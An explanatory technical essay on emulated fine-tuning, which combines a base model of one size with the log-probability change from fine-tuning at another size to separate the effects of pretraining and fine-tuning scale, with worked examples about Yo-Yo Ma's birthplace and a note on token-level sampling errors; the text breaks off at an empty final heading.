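# Emulated fine-tuning: separating what pretraining scale and fine-tuning scale contribute to a language model

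## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the question of which stage does what

Developers build a chat model in two stages: pretraining on a very large and varied body of text, then fine-tuning on a much smaller set of examples or judgments of good behavior. Emulated fine-tuning generates text from several language models at once, so that a model of one size supplies what it learned in pretraining and models of another size supply what fine-tuning taught them about behaving as an assistant. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues devised the technique at Stanford in 2023 to find out which abilities improve when only one of the two stages uses a bigger model. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2024) reports that pretraining a bigger model mainly makes answers more factual, and fine-tuning a bigger model mainly makes them more helpful. Model size is counted in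 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, so a 7B model has seven billion of them.

If factual knowledge comes almost wholly from pretraining, a developer who tunes a small model on excellent conversations will get a fluent assistant with only a small model's factual knowledge. Which stage contributes what also affects which faults further tuning can repair. It might be enough to fix a failure to do what the user asked, but filling gaps in knowledge might require a better base model.

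### Tokens, logits and log-probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

The network's raw output is a list of scores, one per token, and these scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

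$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "Yo-Yo Ma was born in" and the vocabulary holds only three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "1955" and 0 for "Boston". The exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The log-probabilities, using natural logarithms, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Each is the token's logit minus 2.41, so logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant that all the tokens share.

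Logarithms make it easy to compare models. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. The log of the ratio between two models' probabilities is the difference between their log-probabilities. If a second model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90, its log-probability is −0.11, which is 0.30 higher than the first model's. Emulated fine-tuning adds and subtracts log-probabilities in this way.

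### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned. It has been trained only to predict the next token in documents that people wrote for many different purposes. *GPT-4*, OpenAI's March 2023 announcement of that model, describes a corpus with correct and incorrect solutions to math problems, weak and strong reasoning, and a great variety of ideologies. A model that has learned to continue such varied text may answer a question, but it may also produce something far from what the user wanted.

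Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a strong open model. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly continues with George W. Bush. It then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations, a treaty on plant varieties and the weekday on which 2009 began. The model could supply the fact, but nothing in pretraining had rewarded it for stopping there.

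Fine-tuning continues the training of a base model so that it behaves in a desired way. Lambert sorts the methods into three kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token task but changes the text, which now consists of example prompts with good responses.
- Preference fine-tuning starts from comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of several responses. In the classic form, developers train a separate reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make highly scored responses more likely.
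- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest kind, replaces the judgment of taste with a check, for instance whether the final answer to a math problem is correct.

Researchers now usually call these kinds of training, taken together, "post-training". Mitchell and colleagues call them all "fine-tuning", and their method does not distinguish between them.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the recipe that became standard. Contractors wrote demonstrations of good responses to customers' prompts and ranked several model outputs for each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and tuned GPT-3 to score highly on it. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B base model, which showed that fine-tuning could outweigh a more than hundredfold difference in size when people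 judged the outputs. OpenAI thought fine-tuning had given the small model little new knowledge.

### The view in 2023

OpenAI's explanation was that the procedure "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It argued that the tuning could teach the model little that was new, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. A year later, OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from pretraining, and that fine-tuning steered the model. Its evidence was that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not raise GPT-4's exam scores, and lowered them unless OpenAI actively worked to prevent it.

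In the same announcement, the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model picks true statements over appealing false ones. The large improvement appeared after fine-tuning. This suggests that fine-tuning accounts for at least part of the gain on this test, whereas the exam results pointed to pretraining.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the common view the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment (their word for fine-tuning) teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They drew the testable conclusion that if fine-tuning mostly selects a format, a small set of examples should be enough.

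LIMA is a 65B LLaMA base model tuned on 1,000 prompts and responses, most of them from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without any preference training. Crowd workers compared its responses with those of commercial systems on 300 new prompts, and judged them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. This result supports the corollary that a small set of examples can be enough for fine-tuning. It is much less direct evidence that knowledge comes from pretraining, because the workers said which response they preferred and were not asked to check facts. LIMA and GPT-4 also had different base models, so the comparison varied both pretraining and fine-tuning.

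Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did test factual accuracy. They fine-tuned open base models on users' conversations with ChatGPT to see how much of its ability a cheap copy could acquire. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the copies' outputs as equal to ChatGPT's or better. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions, the 13B base model scored 20, its fine-tuned copy 15 and ChatGPT 31. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and its use of lists and summaries, but not its accuracy. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of fine-tuning works as a "knowledge extractor" and does little to change what the model knows.

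Their data leave some doubt about the size of the effect. Natural Questions counts an answer only if it matches the reference exactly, which penalizes a model that has just learned to chat, and they suspected a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. When they tuned the same 13B model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, also written by ChatGPT, its score rose to 27, closing most of the gap to ChatGPT. The score doesn't show whether the tuning taught the model facts or only taught it to give short answers from facts it already had.

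The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis has stayed influential, as Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread*. However, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) judged it "at best, an over-simplification" in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) objects that "knowledge" and "capabilities" never had precise definitions.

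### Why ordinary comparisons cannot test it

Mitchell and colleagues observed that people had repeated this intuition far more than they had tested it. The obvious test is to compare chat models of different sizes from one family, such as Llama-2-chat 7B and Llama-2-chat 70B. But the larger one had both of its stages at 70B. Write $S(b, f)$ for the score of a model with pretraining at size $b$ and fine-tuning at size $f$. The difference between the two released models is then

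$$S(70,70) - S(7,7) = [S(70,7) - S(7,7)] + [S(70,70) - S(70,7)]$$

The first bracket is the gain from larger pretraining and the second is the gain from larger fine-tuning. Both contain $S(70,7)$, the score of a model that nobody has released, so the comparison gives the sum of the two gains but not the size of either.

The same ambiguity affects a result that people often cite as evidence of the importance of pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues also fine-tuned base models of 1.5B, 7B and 13B parameters on their ChatGPT conversations and found that the larger models became clearly better imitations of ChatGPT. They attributed this to the better base model. That is plausible for factual benchmarks, but a larger network may also learn more about how to be helpful from the same conversations, in which case part of the gain comes from fine-tuning.

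Another option is to hold the size fixed and compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. But a base model needs careful prompting before it will attempt a task, while the fine-tuned one does not, so how much fine-tuning appears to add depends on how carefully the experimenter prompted the base model.

Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, show how large this dependence can be. They evaluated released pairs such as gemma-4-31B and its fine-tuned version gemma-4-31B-it on tasks that require a model to call software tools over several turns. On one benchmark, BFCL, eight base models solved an average of 5.59% of tasks in a single attempt. With a simple system prompt and a more tolerant parser for the tool calls, but no change to their parameters, the same models solved 15.63%. The share of tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 15.19% to 49.13%.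 On another benchmark, ACEBench, the same aids made almost no difference (44.24% against 42.63%), so there is no standard correction. An experimenter also cannot simply use one setup for all models, because these aids lowered the scores of the fine-tuned models.

Outsiders can't make even this imperfect comparison for the leading commercial systems. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes, in discussing invented references, that closed models come without a base model for comparison, so the effect of post-training can't be separated from the effect of being that particular model. Even a perfect same-size comparison would answer a narrower question than the one Mitchell and colleagues asked. It would show what fine-tuning does at 7B or at 70B, but not what happens when only the fine-tuning scale increases.

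### The two-by-two grid

Laid out as a grid, the problem is that two of the four cells are empty. For Llama 2 it looks like this:

| | Fine-tuning at 7B | Fine-tuning at 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **Pretraining at 7B** | Llama-2-chat 7B, released | No released model; EFT "down-scaling" |
| **Pretraining at 70B** | No released model; EFT "up-scaling" | Llama-2-chat 70B, released |

Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters of the model it starts from, so it always takes place at that model's size. Fine-tuning the 70B base model therefore gives the model in the bottom-right cell, and more training cannot fill the empty cells, where the two sizes differ. Emulated fine-tuning (EFT) fills them by taking the change that fine-tuning made to the log-probabilities of one size of model and adding it to the log-probabilities of a base model of the other size.

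Mitchell and colleagues illustrate up-scaling with a question about where Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favors places, as the user intended, but does not distinguish the correct city from the wrong one. The small base model gives high probability to both cities and to his year of birth, so the difference between the two small models is a preference for places over years. The large base model favors the correct city over the wrong one but, like the small base model, does not follow the user's intent. Adding the small pair's preference for places to the large base model makes the correct city the most likely answer.

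In the completed two-by-two grid, moving down a column changes only the pretraining size, and moving along a row changes only the fine-tuning size. Under the 2023 view, factuality should rise down the columns and hardly change along the rows. The grid gives two estimates of each effect, and the two may differ. If larger pretraining helps more when fine-tuning is also large, the stages interact, and no single number describes the contribution of either.

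Mitchell and colleagues also offer the up-scaling cell as a lower-compute substitute for fine-tuning the large model, a use that conflicts with the first. If it were a perfect substitute, it would score the same as Llama-2-chat 70B, and the size of the fine-tuned pair would not matter. The finding about helpfulness therefore depends on the cell scoring lower. That shortfall could arise because small-scale fine-tuning teaches less, which is the interpretation Mitchell and colleagues want, or because something goes wrong in transferring the change from one model to another.

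## A fine-tuned model written as a base model plus a behavior delta

To fill the empty cells of the grid, Mitchell and colleagues needed to express the effect of fine-tuning on one model in a form they could apply to another. They used a known result from reinforcement learning. If training maximizes a reward but penalizes departures from the base model, the best possible fine-tuned model multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to one.

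### The reward, the penalty and the best possible model

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a complete response and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ the probability that the base model gives this response. A reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good the response is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

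The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the base model.

Without the penalty, the best model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). The penalty is also needed because the developers' reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). A model that moves far from the base will produce text for which the scores are unreliable.

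For a single prompt, the optimum follows from algebra alone:

1. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses from $\pi$, so both terms fit under one average: $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})]$.
2. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta]$.
3. Since $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r/\beta)$, it can move inside the other logarithm, which gives $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}} \exp(r/\beta)}\right]$.
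4. The denominator is not a probability distribution, because its sum over all responses, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, is usually not one. Dividing it by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution $\pi^*$, and the quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$.

$Z(x)$ depends on the base model and the reward but not on $\pi$, so only the KL term matters. That term is never negative, and it reaches zero only when $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ are the same. The unique optimum is therefore

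$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born, and the only possible answers are "1955", "Paris" and "Boston". A small base model gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The reward is 0 for the year and 3.58 for either place, and $\beta$ is 1. The probability of each place is therefore multiplied by $\exp(3.58)$, or about 36, which gives weights of 0.60, 7.2 and 7.2. Dividing by their sum, 15, gives probabilities of 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48. If $\beta$ is 2, the factor is about 6 and the probabilities are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, which are closer to the base model's.

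The model with probabilities 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 is the optimum when $\beta$ is 1, and it scores 2.71 on the objective. Leaving the base model unchanged scores 1.43. Always answering "Paris" gets the full reward but incurs a penalty of 1.61, for a score of 1.97.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the same formula as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence and the fine-tuned model as the posterior. In the example, the base model's odds of "Paris" against "1955" are 1 to 3. The evidence favors a place over a year by 36 to 1, so the posterior odds are 12 to 1, which matches the fine-tuned model's probabilities of 0.48 and 0.04. The mathematics is older than language models. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and identifies it with the one that justifies variational inference, a standard method for approximating posteriors.

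The Bayesian reading also shows why training is not required. The prior and the evidence define a posterior, which fine-tuning approximates by changing a model's parameters. Emulated fine-tuning leaves the parameters alone and approximates the posterior by changing how tokens are sampled.

### Working back from two models to a reward

Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

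$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Adding it to the reward doesn't change which model is optimal, so the log ratio alone can serve as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train models on people's comparisons without building a separate reward model. In the usual statistical model of these comparisons, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels.

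Mitchell and his coauthors, all of whom had worked on that method, apply the equation in the opposite direction. They start with a fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ft}}$ and its base model, however the fine-tuning took place, and define the reward as $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Putting this into the solution gives

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = \pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)$$

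The right-hand side already sums to one, so $Z(x)$ is 1. The constant $\beta$ cancels, and Mitchell and colleagues set it to 1 from then on. Every fine-tuned model is thus the exact optimum for one particular reward, called its implicit reward. The fine-tuned model's log-probability for a response is the base model's log-probability plus a difference, which they call the behavior delta.

In the example, the log ratios of the fine-tuned to the base probabilities are −2.71 for "1955" and 0.88 for each city. The original rewards were 0 and 3.58, respectively. Each log ratio is lower than its reward by 2.71, the natural logarithm of 15, so we can recover the reward from the two models up to a constant.

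In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) state that fine-tuned models correspond one-to-one with suitably normalized implicit rewards. The normalization must make $\exp(r)$ average 1 under the base model, where $r$ is the reward. Their printed condition omits the exponential, but the argument does not work without it.

The word "reward" can suggest more than the algebra provides. Vicuna, one of the model families in the 2023 experiments, learned by imitating conversations that users had had with ChatGPT, and its training involved no reward at all. Llama-2-chat had supervised fine-tuning first and reinforcement learning afterwards. In the usual recipe, the penalty during reinforcement learning applies to departures from the supervised model and not from the base model. The behavior delta of such a chat model therefore has two parts:

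$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}}{\pi_{\text{sup}}} + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{sup}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

Only the part with $\pi_{\text{chat}}/\pi_{\text{sup}}$ corresponds to the reward that the developers used, and the match is exact only if training reached the optimum. Korbak and colleagues note that a network of a given design may be unable to represent that optimum. If a small network falls short of it, its implicit reward differs from the one its developers used.

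### An identity that holds for any two models

The step from two models to a reward doesn't depend on how either model was made, because it only uses the identity $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot (\pi_{\text{ft}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \pi_{\text{ft}}$. The models need the same vocabulary, so that every token has a probability under both. They also need matching support, meaning that neither gives zero probability to a response the other could produce. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so two ordinary language models with the same vocabulary always have matching support.

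*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) includes the support condition in its derivation. It also cautions that, under its proposed training method, the model's implicit reward changes as the parameters change, so the identity does not mean that training maximized any fixed reward.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, apply the same formula to Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3, which have no training history in common. They asked what implicit reward would turn a small instruction-tuned Gemma into a small instruction-tuned Llama, using a prompt that asks for the greatest thing ever in one word. They weighted the log ratios by how probable each token was under the two models, because raw ratios can be huge for junk tokens that neither model would produce. "Freedom" had the highest score, and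 "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting mark.

Writing Llama as Gemma plus a difference is a sensible way to compare the two models, and Christian and colleagues used this method to study the values that reward models inherit. But Gemma clearly doesn't supply Llama's knowledge, and the difference between them isn't Llama's behavior. The factorization works just as well for this pair as for Llama-2-chat and its base model, so it can't show where a model's knowledge comes from.

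Mitchell and colleagues come close to treating it as such evidence. After deriving the identity, they write that "we now have a clear delineation of the loci of information" from the two stages, with pretraining knowledge in the base log-probabilities and the capabilities gained from fine-tuning in the delta. This is correct as a definition, because the delta is whatever fine-tuning changed in the output probabilities. But that change can include knowledge as well as behavior. If fine-tuning teaches a model who won a recent election, the delta contains that fact. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used a small pair's delta to improve GPT-3.5's answers about recent events. Their method, proxy-tuning, uses nearly the same arithmetic as EFT up-scaling. Base models also have plenty of behavior, such as the tendency to keep writing after they have answered a question.

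### Swapping the base model

The substantive step comes when the base model and the delta have different sizes. Let $N$ be the size of the base model and $M$ the size of the pair that supplies the delta. The emulated model is

$$\pi^N_M(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z^N_M(x)}\,\pi^N_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{\pi^M(y \mid x)}{\pi^M_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

If $N$ and $M$ are equal, the two base-model terms cancel and the formula returns the ordinary fine-tuned model. If they differ, the terms do not cancel and $Z^N_M(x)$ is no longer 1. In practice, the program applies the formula one token at a time and normalizes over the vocabulary at each step, which approximates normalizing over whole responses.

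Up-scaling, where $N$ is larger than $M$, combines a large base model with a small pair's delta. It needs a large base model, which many organizations release freely, and a small model that someone can afford to tune. Generating each token takes one run of the large model and two runs of small ones. Down-scaling combines a small base model with a large pair's delta. It requires the large fine-tuned model to exist already, and sampling from that model directly would take less compute, so down-scaling is useful mainly as an experiment.

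Chijiwa and colleagues describe the swap as keeping the original objective's reward but penalizing departures from the new base model instead of the old one. The emulated model is again an exact optimum, but for a combination of reward and penalty that no developer trained on. Fine-tuning the large model directly on the same data would also produce an implicit reward, and only experiments can show whether that reward resembles the small pair's.

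### Yo-Yo Ma in numbers

Mitchell and colleagues use a question about Yo-Yo Ma to illustrate what up-scaling should do when it works. Ma was born in Paris in 1955, and his family moved to Boston when he was seven. The probabilities below are invented, and the two small models are the ones from the earlier example.

| | 1955 | Paris | Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
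| Small fine-tuned model | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned divided by base | 0.067 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Large base model | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Large base times the ratio | 0.047 | 0.648 | 0.072 |
| Up-scaled model, after normalizing | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The large base model gives "Paris" nine times the probability of "Boston", but its most probable answer is the year. The up-scaled model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.85, higher than in any of the three models it combines.

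Fine-tuning the small model multiplied the odds of either city against the year by 36. Up-scaling multiplies the large base model's odds by the same factor, raising the odds of "Paris" against "1955" from about 0.39 to about 14. The small pair's ratio of fine-tuned to base probability is 2.4 for both cities, so the large base model's 9 to 1 odds between them stay unchanged. In this example, the small pair's fine-tuning shifts the answer toward a city rather than a year, and the large base model determines the odds between the two cities.

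The same sum can be grouped differently:

$$\log \pi^N_M = \log \pi^M + \left(\log \pi^N_{\text{ref}} - \log \pi^M_{\text{ref}}\right) - \log Z^N_M$$

Now the small fine-tuned model is the starting point, and the difference between the large and small base models corrects it. Mitchell and colleagues call this bracketed difference the up-scaling delta. In the example, dividing the large base model's probabilities by the small one's gives 1.17 for the year, 1.35 for Paris and 0.15 for Boston. Multiplying the small fine-tuned model's 0.04, 0.48 and 0.48 by these ratios and normalizing gives 0.06, 0.85 and 0.09 once more. The correction mainly lowers the probability of Boston, from 0.48 to 0.09.

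Scaling up the delta gives different results under the two groupings. Multiplying the behavior delta by 1.5 before adding it to the large base model gives probabilities of 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10, so the year becomes very unlikely and the odds between the cities stay at 9 to 1. Multiplying the up-scaling delta by 1.5 gives 0.06, 0.91 and 0.03, which leaves the year's probability unchanged and makes Boston much less likely. Mitchell and colleagues amplify the up-scaling delta in some of their experiments to make more use of the large base model.

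Earlier work had used both kinds of difference. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) steered a base model away from toxic text or toward a chosen sentiment. It tuned an "expert" on text with the wanted property and an "anti-expert" on text without it, then added the scaled difference between their logits to the base model's logits. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from a large one's and picked the tokens with the biggest difference, among those to which the large model gave a high enough probability.

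### What the conclusion needs beyond the algebra

The split between factuality and helpfulness that Mitchell and colleagues report follows neither from the identity nor from the swap. It rests on four further premises:

- The delta keeps its meaning on another base model. The change that fine-tuning made at one size has to be roughly what it would contribute at the other.
- Sampling token by token comes close enough to the formula, which is about complete responses. The Yo-Yo Ma example avoids this problem because each answer is a single token.
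- The metrics separate the two traits. "He was born in 1955" contains no false statement, so a count of factual errors would pass it although it does not answer the question. A judge of helpfulness, on the other hand, may well give a higher rating to an answer because it is correct.
- The effects roughly add, so that the gain from scaling one stage does not depend much on the size of the other.

Chijiwa and colleagues prove a limited guarantee about the delta. If the new base model is within a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the old one, and no response has an exponentiated reward far above the average, then the difference between the old and new tuned models is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This helps anyone who replaces a model with a slightly updated version. It helps much less with up-scaling, which is only worth doing where the large and small base models differ, as they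 do about Boston.

Down-scaling shows how the premise could fail. Suppose the large fine-tuned model assigns probabilities of 0.10 to "1955", 0.81 to "Paris" and 0.09 to "Boston" (again invented numbers). Fine-tuning has tripled the large base model's probability for each city and divided its probability for the year by seven. Applying this delta to the small base model gives 0.07 for the year and 0.47 for each city. The down-scaled model answers the user's question but guesses at the city, as expected under the 2023 view.

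Now suppose the large fine-tuned model gives 0.10, 0.87 and 0.03 instead. Fine-tuning has also sharpened the choice between the cities, as training that rewards correct answers might do. The down-scaled model then gives 0.09, 0.69 and 0.22. The small base model still has no preference between Paris and Boston, so the down-scaled model's preference comes entirely from the delta. An experimenter who measured only the outputs would see factuality improve with fine-tuning scale, but could not tell whether fine-tuning taught the large model a fact or made it rely more on one it already had.

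The same numbers can be used to check whether the two effects add. The score here is the probability of "Paris", which is 0.48 for the small fine-tuned model. Up-scaling adds 0.37. If the delta does not favor any city, down-scaling changes the score by −0.01. Together, the two changes predict 0.83 for the large fine-tuned model, close to its actual 0.81. If the delta also favors Paris, down-scaling adds 0.21 and the prediction becomes 1.06, which is impossible for a probability. The actual value is 0.87. Log-probabilities add by construction in emulated fine-tuning, but scores computed from the resulting text need not.

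## Sampling token by token and the errors it introduces

The formula for the emulated model reweights complete answers, so its normalizer $Z^N_M(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. No computer can evaluate that sum. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{450}$ different sequences of 100 tokens. Mitchell and colleagues instead normalize over the vocabulary at every step:

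$$\log\tilde\pi(y_t) = \log\pi^N_{\text{ref}}(y_t) + \log\pi^M(y_t) - \log\pi^M_{\text{ref}}(y_t) - \log Z(x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix (the tokens generated so far), $y_t$ is the next token, and each model's probability for it depends on the prompt and the prefix. This approximation can favor different answers than the original formula does. Dividing by the small base model's probability can cause a separate error when that probability is tiny and inaccurate.

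### The weight each token should have

A program could sample from the whole-answer formula one token at a time if it knew the right weight for each token. To find this weight, write $\exp r$ for the small pair's ratio on a complete answer, and $\mathbb{E}_N[\exp r \mid s]$ for its average when the large base model completes the partial answer $s$. Adding up all the answers that begin with a given prefix and token gives

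$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi^N_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_N[\exp r \mid y_{<t}, y_t]}{\mathbb{E}_N[\exp r \mid y_{<t}]}$$

The fraction is above 1 if the token leads the large base model to better answers than it would reach on average from the prefix.

EFT uses the small pair's token ratio in place of this fraction. Reweighting the small base model's answers by $\exp r$ gives back the small fine-tuned model exactly, so the same derivation at the small size shows what the token ratio measures:

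$$\frac{\pi^M(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^M_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_M[\exp r \mid y_{<t}, y_t]}{\mathbb{E}_M[\exp r \mid y_{<t}]}$$

The averages are now over the small base model's completions. EFT therefore weights a token by how well the small base model would continue from it, even though the large base model helps generate the rest. The two weights agree on the last token of an answer, since nothing follows it, and wherever the two base models would continue identically. They can differ a lot when an early token requires a long continuation that only the large model can complete, as may happen on reasoning benchmarks.

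### An example with two routes

Suppose an answer starts with token A or token B, and both base models give each a probability of 0.5. A could begin a difficult method of solving a problem, and B a routine one. Either method can lead to a good or bad ending, and fine-tuning gives good endings a weight of 9 and bad endings a weight of 1. The small base model reaches a good ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.5 after B. For the large base model, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5.

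Under the small base model, the average weight is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8 after A and 5 after B, so the small fine-tuned model gives A a probability of 1.8/6.8, or about 26%. EFT gives A the same probability, because the large base model assigns equal probability to the two first tokens. But under the large base model, the average weight is 8.2 after A and 5 after B, so the exact target gives A a probability of 8.2/13.2, or about 62%.

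| Answer | Small base | Small fine-tuned | Large base | Exact target | EFT up-scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good ending | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| A, bad ending | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| B, good ending | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| B, bad ending | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

EFT's error is entirely in the choice of route at the first token. The delta reflects the small model's inability to follow route A, but EFT applies it to a large model that follows the route well. Once the first token is A, a good ending has a probability of 99% under both EFT and the exact target.

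The effect on quality is modest here, with EFT reaching a good ending 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the exact target. Down-scaling loses more quality. If fine-tuning gave endings the same weights of 9 and 1 at the large size, the large pair's delta would favor A, and the down-scaled model would choose A 62% of the time. But the small base model rarely ends well after A, and reweighting only raises its chance of doing so to 50%. Overall, the down-scaled model ends well 65% of the time, while the exact formula would give 79%, the same as the small fine-tuned model.

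An experimenter who saw only the outputs would conclude that a larger fine-tuning scale had made answers worse, even though both pairs had learned identical preferences. This could matter for factuality, because a large pair's delta may make the small base model more likely to start a sentence that needs a date or name it cannot reliably supply. If the down-scaled model then makes an error, that error is partly due to the sampling method rather than to what fine-tuning taught.

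### Value functions and whose continuations they describe

The standard tool for this problem in reinforcement learning is the value function, which estimates the future reward from a partial answer. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, define the value as the average reward when a frozen base model completes the answer. They prove that the best policy for their token-level objective multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the exponential of the value after that token. They train a separate network, the prefix scorer, to predict these values.

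This takes the expectation under the right model, but the objective Mudgal and colleagues use differs slightly from the whole-answer one because it uses the average reward, whereas the exact weight uses the average of the exponentiated reward. In the example, where the rewards are log 9 and 0, their rule would choose A about 71% of the time instead of 62%. They note that their token-level formulation is more restrictive than the sequence-level one.

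Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a version that does match the whole-answer formula. For a model tuned to the optimum, they show that

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = r_t + V^*(y_{<t}, y_t) - V^*(y_{<t})$$

where $r_t$ is any reward for the token itself and $V^*$ is the value. The right-hand side is the token's advantage, or how much better it is than what the model could expect before choosing it. With $\beta$ set to 1, $\exp V^*$ is the average of $\exp r$ over the reference model's completions. They apply the result to EFT and proxy-tuning by name and conclude that the small pair supplies an advantage. Since the reference model in that pair is the small base model, the advantage is correct for the small base model and possibly wrong for the large one.

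How wrong it is in practice has to be measured. Mudgal and colleagues report that a prefix scorer trained for one base model also helped with another, without retraining. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) steer large models with the log ratios of a pair of small models. They treat the ratio for a partial answer as an approximation of its long-run value, but acknowledge that the model writing the answer may not be able to achieve that value.

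The same issue arises when a program forces a language model to follow a grammar. An answer then has weight 1 if it satisfies the constraint and 0 otherwise, so the average in the exact formula becomes the probability that the model's finished answer will do so. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) describes a lightweight predictor that estimates this correction from the parser's state and the candidate token, but chat answers have no parser to supply that information.

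### Correcting the choice of route

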